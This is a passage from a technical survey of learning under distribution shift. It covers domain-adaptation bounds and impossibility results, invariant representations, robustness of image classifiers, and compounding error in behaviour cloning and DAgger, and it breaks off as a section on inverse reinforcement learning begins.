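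Unlabelled deployment inputs don't help either, because they have the same distribution in both worlds. The bound rises with the number of possible labels. If there are $k$ labels and one world for each, any answer is wrong in $k-1$ of the $k$ worlds, so in some world the error is at least $q(1 - 1/k)$. For ten labels and $q = 0.2$, that is 0.18. For squared loss, if the correct outputs in the two worlds differ by $2a$ throughout the region, predicting the midpoint minimizes the larger of the two losses, and the loss in at least one world is still at least $qa^2$.

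The argument works only if both worlds are possible. A correct parametric model such as the quadratic leaves only one world that fits the training data, so it can extrapolate. Labelled examples from the region also help, to a degree that depends on what else the learner may assume. One label is enough to tell A and B apart if they are the only candidates, but it settles only its own input if each input's label is independent of all the others. Similarly, more than one reward function can fit the same demonstrations.

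### An upper bound and its four terms

The best-known positive result comes from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and bounded its deployment error. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

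$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \frac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error on the training distribution, or source error. The second is half the HΔH-divergence, estimated from $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The square-root term allows for the error in that estimate and tends to zero as $m$ grows. In it, $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$.

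To define the divergence, take two classifiers from $H$ and collect all the inputs on which they disagree. HΔH is the family of all sets that arise this way, and

$$d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q) = 2 \sup_{A \in H\Delta H} |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

If $H$ consists of thresholds on a line, for instance, two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so HΔH is a family of intervals. The divergence depends only on how much $P$ and $Q$ differ in the probability they assign to sets in HΔH, so it never exceeds twice the total variation distance. One can estimate it by finding the member of HΔH that best separates training inputs from deployment inputs. The estimate is 0 if no member does better than guessing and 2 if one separates them perfectly.

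The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single member of $H$ can achieve on the two distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)].$$

It depends on the deployment labels, so a developer without any such labels cannot estimate it.

Apart from the sampling term, the proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a deployment input, then either $h^*$ is also wrong there or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h)$ is at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus the probability of disagreement under $Q$. By the definition of the divergence, that probability exceeds the probability of disagreement under $P$ by at most $\frac12 d_{H\Delta H}$. Under $P$, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which has probability at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

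More data does not shrink the true divergence or $\lambda$, but these terms, like the total variation distance in the earlier bound, do not necessarily represent loss that remains. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's threshold example, the HΔH-divergence is 1, so this upper bound never falls below 0.5 even though the deployment error tends to zero. Showing that loss persists requires a lower bound, such as the one from the two-world argument.

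### Which assumptions are not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) gave such lower bounds in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They asked which assumptions about $P$ and $Q$ guarantee that some learner succeeds with any finite amounts of labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs. The assumptions they considered were covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small $\lambda$.

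| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small $\lambda$ | Yes, even for ordinary empirical risk minimisation |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small $\lambda$ | No |

The first row follows from the upper bound. For each of the other rows, the theorem states that there is a pair of input distributions on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions and, with probability at least 1/2, gives the learner a deployment error of at least 1/2.

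The construction for covariate shift and small divergence uses 2,000 equally spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999. Training inputs are uniform on the odd-numbered points, deployment inputs are uniform on the even-numbered ones, and every training label is 0. The class $H$ contains the thresholds that output 1 to the left of some point and 0 from that point on. In any interval, the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so the interval's probabilities in training and deployment differ by at most 1/1,000. The divergence, which compares the two distributions only on intervals, is therefore at most 0.002.

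Now let the even points all have the label 1 in one world and the label 0 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no point occurs in both training and deployment and so none can have two different labels. The training labels and the unlabelled deployment inputs are the same in both worlds. Any classifier's deployment error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

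The missing assumption is that $\lambda$ is small. In the world where every even point has the label 0, a threshold at the far left is right everywhere, so $\lambda = 0$. In the other world, the best threshold is right on point 0 and all the odd points but wrong on the 999 other even points, so $\lambda = 0.999$. Assuming a small $\lambda$ rules out this second world, so the learner can answer 0 everywhere. The guarantee in the first row of the table therefore relies on a claim about deployment labels that the training data cannot confirm.

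The construction for covariate shift and small $\lambda$ confines the ambiguity to a region where training inputs are rare. Suppose 99% of training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, with the label 1 up to 0.97 and 0 after that. The remaining 1% are odd-numbered points between 0.99 and 1, all with the label 1. Deployment consists entirely of the even-numbered points in that interval, again all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. If they are all 1, a threshold at 1 is right in deployment and wrong on 2% of training inputs. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.97 is right in deployment and wrong on 1% of training inputs. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.02 in both worlds, and the learner still cannot tell which world it is in. This time the divergence is close to its maximum of 2.

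In both constructions, training and deployment never share a point. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues chose this for clarity and remark that giving the missing points a tiny training weight would not change the phenomena. This is right about guarantees, since no single sample size is enough for every possible weight. But if the positive weight is fixed and the set of points is finite, a learner that memorises labels eventually sees them all, and its error tends to zero. The loss is then like that from the state that had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training, rather than the state that never appeared.

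### What weighting and unlabelled inputs can do

The same paper gives two examples in which importance weighting has opposite effects. In both, training inputs are uniform on 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and the label 1 everywhere else, and deployment inputs are uniform on 0.99 to 1. The best unweighted threshold predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it, which misclassifies the last 1% of training inputs but gets the 2% before them right. If deployment labels match the training labels, as covariate shift requires, this threshold is wrong on every deployment input, and weighting moves it to the right and reduces the error to zero. If all deployment labels are instead 0, the unweighted threshold is always right and the weighted one is always wrong. The labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs are identical in the two cases. So even when the training data covers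 every deployment input, weighting is safe only if covariate shift holds, and checking this requires labels from deployment.

In some cases, unlabelled deployment inputs remove the whole loss. Redko and colleagues report a theorem about learners that must return a half-space, a rule that answers 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Three points lie on a straight line, and each makes up a third of training. The two ends have the label 1, and the centre has the label 0. Deployment uses the centre and one of the ends equally often. No half-space can contain both ends without the centre, so the learner must get at least one point wrong. If that point is the centre or the end that deployment uses, the learner is wrong half the time in deployment. Labelled training examples don't show which end deployment uses, but a few unlabelled deployment inputs do, so the learner can get only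 the unused end wrong and make no errors in deployment. Training covers every deployment input here, and a learner that could return any rule would memorise the three labels.

### Domains too large to sample

Training can formally cover the deployment inputs and still be of little use. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes covariate shift, a strong relationship between the training and deployment input distributions, and a small class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for deployment. Even then, the total number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger.

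A simple construction shows how this can happen. Let the domain have $N$ inputs, and give a random half of them the label 1 and the rest the label 0. Training draws from all $N$ inputs equally. Deployment draws from only one of the halves, so always answering with that half's label is perfectly accurate there. The density ratio is never more than 2. Yet the learner can tell which half deployment uses only if some deployment input also appears among its labelled training examples, because without such a match the samples carry almost no information about which half it is.

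With $n$ labelled training examples and $m$ unlabelled deployment inputs, the expected number of matches is $nm/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs. Forty yes-or-no features make $N$ about a trillion. With 100,000 samples of each kind, the expected number is then 0.01, and the learner is nearly always guessing. With a million of each, it is 1. A thousand labelled examples and a billion unlabelled inputs also give 1, so the samples can be very unequal in size. This fits another result of Ben-David and Urner's. In settings where they obtain nearly matching upper bounds, most of the samples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, and the labelled sample only has to be as large as the VC dimension normally requires.

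By the definitions used so far, this is estimation error, because for any fixed $N$ it tends to zero as the sample grows. The shift at most doubles the error on the training distribution, but that error is already close to 1/2 for a learner trained on a million of a trillion patternless labels. Real labels have patterns, and the theorem matters in practice only to the extent that the learner lacks information about which ones to rely on.

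### Making training and deployment inputs look alike

The upper bound suggested a method that became popular with neural networks. A developer cannot reduce $\lambda$ directly but can make the first two terms of the bound small. To do this, the developer trains a network to learn features with nearly the same distribution in training and deployment, along with a classifier that has a low training error on those features. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) used a one-dimensional example in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* to show that the deployment error can still be as high as possible.

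In their example, training inputs are uniform on $[-1, 0]$ and have the label 1 above $-1/2$. Deployment inputs are uniform on $[1, 2]$ and have the label 1 below $3/2$. A classifier that outputs 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ and 0 elsewhere makes no errors on either distribution, so $\lambda = 0$ for any class that contains it. The feature map adds 1 to every input up to 0 and subtracts 1 from every positive input, which makes both distributions uniform on $[0, 1]$. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in training and to the lower half in deployment. Every classifier on the new feature is wrong about each value in exactly one of the two, so its two error rates add up to 1, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. A classifier that is perfect in training is therefore wrong on every deployment input.

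Mapping deployment inputs to $2 - x$ instead of $x - 1$ would have worked. The mapped inputs are still uniform on $[0, 1]$, but the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in both training and deployment. The training labels and the unlabelled inputs give no basis for choosing between the two maps, so this is the two-world problem again, with two feature maps in place of two labellings.

Matching the features between training and deployment can also force errors when the labels are not equally common in both. Suppose that half of all training inputs have the label 1, against 90% in deployment. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses only those features predicts 1 for the same share $s$ of inputs in both. Its error is at least $|s - 0.5|$ in training and $|s - 0.9|$ in deployment, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4, and perfect training accuracy means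 a deployment error of 40% or more. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the sum of the two errors, based on a distance between the two label distributions. Their bound is only about 0.07 in this example, and they note that it is not necessarily the tightest.

They also trained networks of this type on three collections of digit images, in four combinations of training and deployment set. Accuracy on the deployment set rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theory, because the digits occur with different frequencies in the three collections. But the collections also differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the cause.

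### How far the worst case matters

An obvious objection to the theorems is that real-world labels aren't chosen to defeat a learner. Giving odd and even points opposite labels is artificial, and in most problems neighbouring inputs have similar labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that domain adaptation works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. They take their theorems as a reason to look for better assumptions, preferably ones that a subject expert could judge.

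The objection is right about the size of the loss. Suppose that background knowledge gives world A a probability of 0.99. A learner that follows A then has an expected loss of $0.01q$ from the uncovered region. For $q = 0.2$, that is 0.002 instead of 0.1. More samples from $P$ don't change the 0.99, because both worlds make those samples equally likely, so the remaining 0.002 doesn't depend on $n$, just as the 0.1 didn't. Background knowledge reduces this loss in proportion to its reliability, but the developer cannot estimate that reliability from samples of $P$.

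*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes missing coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. The resulting loss has to be measured experimentally, and much of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Image classifiers on new test sets

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on ordinary test data with their accuracy on shifted data. They used variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard sets of labelled photographs, as well as satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic pose-estimation task. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell close to a straight line in most cases. This held across network designs, training settings, training-set sizes and training durations. The pattern was weaker for some artificial corruptions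 of CIFAR-10 and for microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. The 2010 upper bound allows much more scatter than they found, so domain adaptation theory doesn't explain the line.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, lies above this line, meaning that it was much more accurate on shifted photographs than earlier models with the same ImageNet accuracy. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the loss function. To separate the effect of language from that of the data, they recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet photographs, so that they could train on the same images with and without text.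 They found that the main cause was the more diverse training distribution $P$, and that the other four factors, including the training set size $n$, contributed little or nothing.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under shifts that gradually increase in strength. Larger models lost less accuracy. In one model family, DeiT3, this benefit came from their higher accuracy on unshifted images. When the analysis held that accuracy fixed, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was $-0.358$, so larger models tended to do slightly worse. This result is a correlation and covers only that family.

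*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar correction to language models. Models that do well on their own domain tend to do well on others too, so scores on any two shifted test sets will appear related. The study therefore removes the effect of in-domain performance before measuring whether success on one shifted test set goes with success on another. Without this step, a developer could mistake general competence for robustness to a particular shift.

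A close fit to a line can also mislead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, notes that researchers usually judge the pattern by $R^2$, the share of variation that the line accounts for. Its subtitle links training on uncurated text embeddings (numerical representations of text) to model collapse and to spurious predictions of performance under shift. Such spurious predictions could arise, for example, if some models have collapsed to giving the same answer every time, which puts them all at one point on the plot. A cluster of working models elsewhere is then enough to produce a high $R^2$, even if accuracy on the two test sets is unrelated within that cluster. The study also plots a score that weights each class equally, because shifts often come with class imbalance and plain accuracy may be insensitive to it.

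### Rising accuracy and the existence of a limit

Accuracy on shifted images has risen a great deal, and one might conclude that there is no limit of the kind the theorems describe. The rare state shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose again that 20% of deployment consists of a state that never occurs in training, where models are right half the time, and that accuracy on everything else is the same in training and deployment. If training accuracy is $a$, deployment accuracy is

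$$0.8a + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.8a.$$

As better models raise $a$ from 60% to 100%, deployment accuracy rises from 58% to 90%. Every model lies on a straight line ($R^2 = 1$), but no amount of training data can gain the last 10 points. The rise shows only that estimation or approximation error was still shrinking on the inputs that training covers.

Extending a fitted line to perfect training accuracy doesn't settle whether errors would remain under shift either, because the result depends on how the axes are scaled. Miller and colleagues rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the pattern straighter. On that scale, 100% is infinitely far away, so any rising line leads to 100% on both test sets. For a line with slope 1 and intercept $-1$, training accuracies of 90%, 99% and 99.9% correspond to shifted accuracies of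 about 61%, 91% and 98%. A straight line on ordinary axes through the first two of these points would reach only about 94% at perfect training accuracy, leaving 6% error. Models with training accuracies between 90% and 99% might not be enough to decide between the two predictions.

Image classifiers have also improved for two different reasons. Some newer models used better methods or more samples from the same source, while others, like CLIP, used a different training distribution. Gains from changing the distribution are compatible with a limit for the old one, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest that these gains mattered most for robustness. To test for a limit directly, a developer would have to keep $P$ fixed, increase $n$ and measure accuracy separately on the kinds of input that $P$ leaves out. In the rare-state example, that accuracy would stay at 50% while overall accuracy rose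 from 58% to 90%.

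## Copying an expert: how a learner's own mistakes change the states it meets

In the examples so far, the deployment distribution did not depend on what the model did. A system that takes a sequence of actions partly determines its own deployment distribution, because each action affects the next state it meets. The simplest way to train such a system is behaviour cloning. The developer records the states an expert meets and the actions they take, then uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the state. This model is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. A policy cloned from a driver, for example, might predict the steering angle from the camera image.

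A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few images from the edge of the road. If the cloned policy steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, where the policy has had little training and is more likely to steer wrong again. This is covariate shift caused by the policy's own mistakes, and researchers call the result compounding error.

### How the cost grows with the length of the task

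In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the cost of these mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $J(\pi)$ the expected total cost of following $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that $\hat\pi$ would choose a different action from the expert's in the state the expert meets at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

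For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the proof is short. Imagine that the expert and the learned policy start in the same state and that the same chance events happen to both. They stay in the same states until the policy makes its first mistake, so the probability that this happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on, the policy can cost at most 1 more than the expert at each of the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps. Therefore

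$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = \varepsilon T^2.$$

Suppose that a cloned driver leaves the road with probability $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at each step, never gets back, and pays 1 for that step and every later one. The probability of being off the road at step $t$ is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

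Over 100 steps this comes to about 4.89, roughly half the bound $\varepsilon T^2 = 10$. For a driver who made mistakes equally often but steered back at once, the total would be only $\varepsilon T = 0.1$.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Returns at once, 100 steps | Never returns, 100 steps | Never returns, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.89 | 18.83 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 2.48 | 9.72 |
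| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the loss, but halving $\varepsilon$ roughly halves it, and the loss goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. This happens even though the demonstrations don't cover off-road states at all, since the expert never leaves the road. The share of deployment spent off the road shrinks as the policy improves, whereas in the earlier rare-state example the missing state made up 20% of deployment whatever the learner did. A perfect copy of the expert would meet only the expert's states. Compounding therefore multiplies ordinary error, but it leaves irreducible loss only if something else keeps $\varepsilon$ above zero.

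### When the error per step has a floor

More demonstrations do not always reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cloned a human player of a racing game with a policy that computed the steering angle as a linear function of the pixels in a small image. The cloned policy kept falling off the track, and more laps by the expert did not help, because most laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. In their Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the visible screen. Performance again stopped improving as expert data accumulated. Mario often got stuck against obstacles, and the expert had never demonstrated how to get free because it always jumped well before reaching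 them.

These tests combine the two usual reasons for a floor: the expert has information the learner lacks, and the policy class is too simple to represent the expert. To isolate the effect of missing information, suppose one step in a thousand requires a turn that the expert makes after a radio warning, and the learner receives only camera images. No amount of data lets the learner predict these turns, so $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.001 and the cloned driver's loss stays at 4.89. If a car can return to the road at once, a learner with the same camera that knew how to recover would have a loss of 0.1. In the four-term decomposition, that 0.1 is noise, and the other 4.79 is irreducible deployment loss for a learner that has only the expert's demonstrations and no assumption from which to infer how to recover.

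*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation learning problems into three regimes by whether the policy class contains the expert and whether the expert visits the states that the learner will visit.

| Regime | Class contains the expert? | Expert visits the learner's states? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning with unlimited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
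| Easy | Yes | Not required | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, with density ratio at most $C$ | up to order $CT\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | up to order $T^2\varepsilon$ |

In the Goldilocks regime, a developer with a simulator can run the learned policy, see which states it meets and weight the recorded demonstrations to match. Spencer and colleagues prove that this reduces the extra loss to order $T\varepsilon$ without new demonstrations. In the hard regime there is nothing to reweight, and they argue that the extra loss inevitably grows quadratically with $T$ unless the expert gives more advice. They speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in real applications. Their experiments don't test this, because the standard benchmarks they examined were all in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well.

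### The brake light

A cloned policy can also predict the expert's actions well by relying on something that is correlated with them but doesn't cause them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal misidentification and give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is masked, the model learns to brake for pedestrians and drives better, although it has less information.

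A small training error can hide the problem. Suppose the expert brakes for one continuous stretch of 50 frames in every 1,000. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on only two of those 1,000 frames, the first frame of the stretch and the first frame after it ends. In deployment, the light is off at the start, so a policy that follows this rule never brakes and the light never comes on.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. When run on the tasks themselves, the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In Pong, they scored worse despite having a lower held-out loss. De Haan and colleagues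 also reproduce results by Wang and co-workers from a realistic driving game, where adding the car's past positions lowered held-out perplexity from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better) but nearly doubled the average number of collisions, from 3.38 to 6.49.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss would survive unlimited data. Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion is the wrong diagnosis for these experiments, because the learner could observe every relevant variable. With unlimited demonstrations that cover all the states, and a policy class that contains the expert, behaviour cloning would find the right policy. The brake-light arithmetic supports them as long as pedestrians are clearly visible, since a rule that reacts to pedestrians then makes no errors, compared with two in 1,000 for a rule based on the light. The cases that recovered with more demonstrations also fit this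 view, but the complete failures might reflect either too little data or a loss that more data would not remove.

But Spencer and colleagues agree that if the expert acts on something the learner cannot observe, performance can be poor even with infinite data. In the same example, suppose the camera is bad, and a shape resembling a pedestrian appears in 80% of the frames in which the expert brakes and 4% of the others, independently of the light. If the learner cannot see the light, the expert is 51% likely to be braking when the shape appears, so the best prediction is to brake. If the light is visible and off, that probability falls to 2%, because the expert is rarely just starting to brake. However large $n$ is, the most accurate policy on the expert's data therefore follows the light and ignores the shape, and in deployment it never brakes. A policy trained without the light would brake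 in 80% of the frames that call for it. The difference is a mismatch gap, which the developer can remove in this example by hiding the light from the learner.

In most real problems, nobody knows in advance which input to hide. De Haan and colleagues train one network on many random subsets of the inputs, then choose a subset by asking the expert about selected states or by running the network with different subsets and comparing the rewards. Both options require information beyond the demonstrations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers the narrower case where the misleading input is known to be the previous action, which makes it possible to train without access to the environment.

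### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding error is to collect expert advice where the learner actually goes. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows in its simplest form:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. Run the learned policy and record the states it visits.
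3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, and return to step 2.
5. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in early rounds so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

The guarantee uses two quantities. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves over the states visited in all $N$ rounds, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a strongly convex loss that is at least as large as the 0-1 loss, and unlimited trajectories in each round, Ross and colleagues prove that some policy in the sequence satisfies

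$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

once the number of rounds is of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors. The main term comes from comparing the learned policy with versions that hand control to the expert after some number of steps. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$ times the probability of a mistake at that step, and adding up all $T$ steps gives $uT$ times the average error.

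If the expert can steer an off-road car back at once, $u = 1$, and the main term for the driver is 0.1 instead of 4.89. If the car is stuck in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than for behaviour cloning. DAgger also doesn't remove the floor on the error per step that exists when the policy class cannot represent the expert. $\varepsilon_N$ may be larger than the original $\varepsilon$ because the policy now has to be right in more kinds of states.

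In the racing game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds, while an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice per lap after 20. In Super Mario Bros., the best version travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, a mistake changes only the previously predicted letter in the next input.

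DAgger is demanding for the expert, who has to give the right action in states that only a bad driver would reach, without being in control of the car. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, and it may be dangerous to let an unfinished policy drive at all. DAgger remains a standard method, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant to test how much compounding error matters for current robot policies. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead studies letting the learner abstain partway through a task when the environment itself has changed.

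### When the length of the task stops mattering

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound takes the error per step as given, but $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more information. For a deterministic expert and a class of $K$ deterministic policies that contains the expert, consider a policy that has probability $p$ of making at least one mistake somewhere in a demonstration. It matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy that matches them all therefore has

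$$p \le \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.0017, whether a demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand. The extra loss is at most $pT$, which is a fraction $p$ of the maximum possible loss $T$, however long the task is.

Foster and co-workers proved a more general result in 2024, which also covers experts who act at random. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates it for policies trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. The policy and the expert each produce a distribution over whole trajectories, and the squared Hellinger distance between the two, a measure of how much they differ, is at most $2\ln(K/\delta)/n$. The Hellinger distance limits how much worse the policy can do than the expert on any score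 between 0 and 1 for the whole trajectory. The result requires that the policy class contain the expert and that the size of the class not grow with $T$, for example because the same parameters govern every step.

Without the first condition, dependence on $T$ returns. Rohatgi and colleagues give problems in which the best policy in the class has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but training with the logarithmic loss on unlimited data still returns a policy with a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2 T$ (until it reaches a constant). Compounding multiplies an error that more data cannot remove. A better method can in principle avoid the factor of $T$ with the same data, but they show that no objective that sums losses over steps can. For a simple class of linear models, they also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm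 removes the growth with $T$. The result applies to language models, which generate text one token at a time, when they are too limited to represent their training text.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

The argument about matching demonstrations also fails when actions are continuous. A policy that chooses a steering angle is almost never exactly right, so its error probability $p$ is 1 even if every error is tiny. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show this for functions of limited slope on an interval. With $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can reduce its average error to order $1/n$, but its expected 0-1 loss is still 1.

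Small errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. A simplified version of their example has a one-dimensional state $x$ and an action $a$, with

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + a_t, \qquad \rho > 1.$$

The sign is fixed, but the learner doesn't know it and can't infer it from the demonstrations, because the expert keeps $x$ at zero. Near zero, a smooth policy is approximately $a = kx$, which multiplies any deviation at each step by $k + \rho$ in one world and by $k - \rho$ in the other. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has size $\rho$ or more. With $\rho = 1.05$, a deviation of 0.001 can grow to 0.13 after 100 steps and to 17 after 200. This is the two-world problem again, except that for a fixed $T$ the loss still tends to zero with more demonstrations, because they make the first deviation smaller.

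Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, both on its own and under the expert's control. The table compares their results with Foster and colleagues' result. In the table, $\varepsilon_n$ is the error a learner can achieve on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations.

| Result | Assumptions | Error in deployment |
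|---|---|---|
| Foster and co-workers | Class contains the expert; learner can match the expert's action probabilities closely | No dependence on $T$, for a total score between 0 and 1 |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable systems | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; smooth policy without memory, whose random noise is the same in every state | At least of order $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$ in the worst case, up to a cap |
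| Simchowitz and colleagues, systems unstable without control | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; enough state dimensions; any policy | At least of order $2^T\varepsilon_n$ in the worst case, up to a cap |

For $T = 100$, the two growth factors are about 131 and $10^{30}$. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting the first takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations, and offsetting the second takes about $10^{60}$ times as many. The added loss is still estimation error by the definition used here, but in the second case no developer could collect enough data to remove it.

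These are worst cases, and their assumptions suggest ways to avoid them. Simchowitz and colleagues show that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out enough, for example because someone adds random noise to the expert's controls and the expert corrects for it. For stable systems, a less simple policy can also help. One example is action chunking, a common robotics technique in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. In their simulations of a difficult stable system, ordinary behaviour cloning did worse in deployment as training continued, even though its loss on held-out expert data fell. Chunking avoided the exponential growth, probably because a stable system damps deviations while the policy isn't reacting to them.

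Why chunking works in practice is less clear. A common explanation is that it reduces the number of decisions and so the effective length of the task, but fewer decisions are not necessary for the benefit. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that acts on an older state, but still makes a decision at every step, achieves the same theoretical reduction in compounding error.

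Other recent work examines what happens after a mistake, which held-out error does not measure. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses robots in which a low-level controller turns the policy's output into movement. Stiff controllers with little damping amplify the policy's errors most, so ranking controller settings by held-out loss alone can give the wrong order. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how errors spread from individual states in chunked policies. States where errors clearly died out were uncommon, and amplification was common among the states that gave a clear measurement. The study recommends perturbing the system during training so that the data include deviations the policy has to recover from.

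## Rewards inferred from demonstrations and used in a changed environment

A cloned policy reproduces the expert's actions, which suit the environment where the expert worked. A careful driver steers and brakes differently on ice than on dry asphalt, but a policy cloned from dry-road recordings has no basis for adjusting to ice. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what the expert wants. The learner looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, then computes a policy for that reward in the new environment.

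The usual model is a Markov decision process. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$. These probabilities are called the dynamics. The agent receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for each move and tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum of $\gamma^t R$ over all steps $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy's regret is the best policy's expected return minus its own. In the cases below, the expert's reward stays the same between training and deployment, and only the dynamics change.

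### What unlimited demonstrations determine

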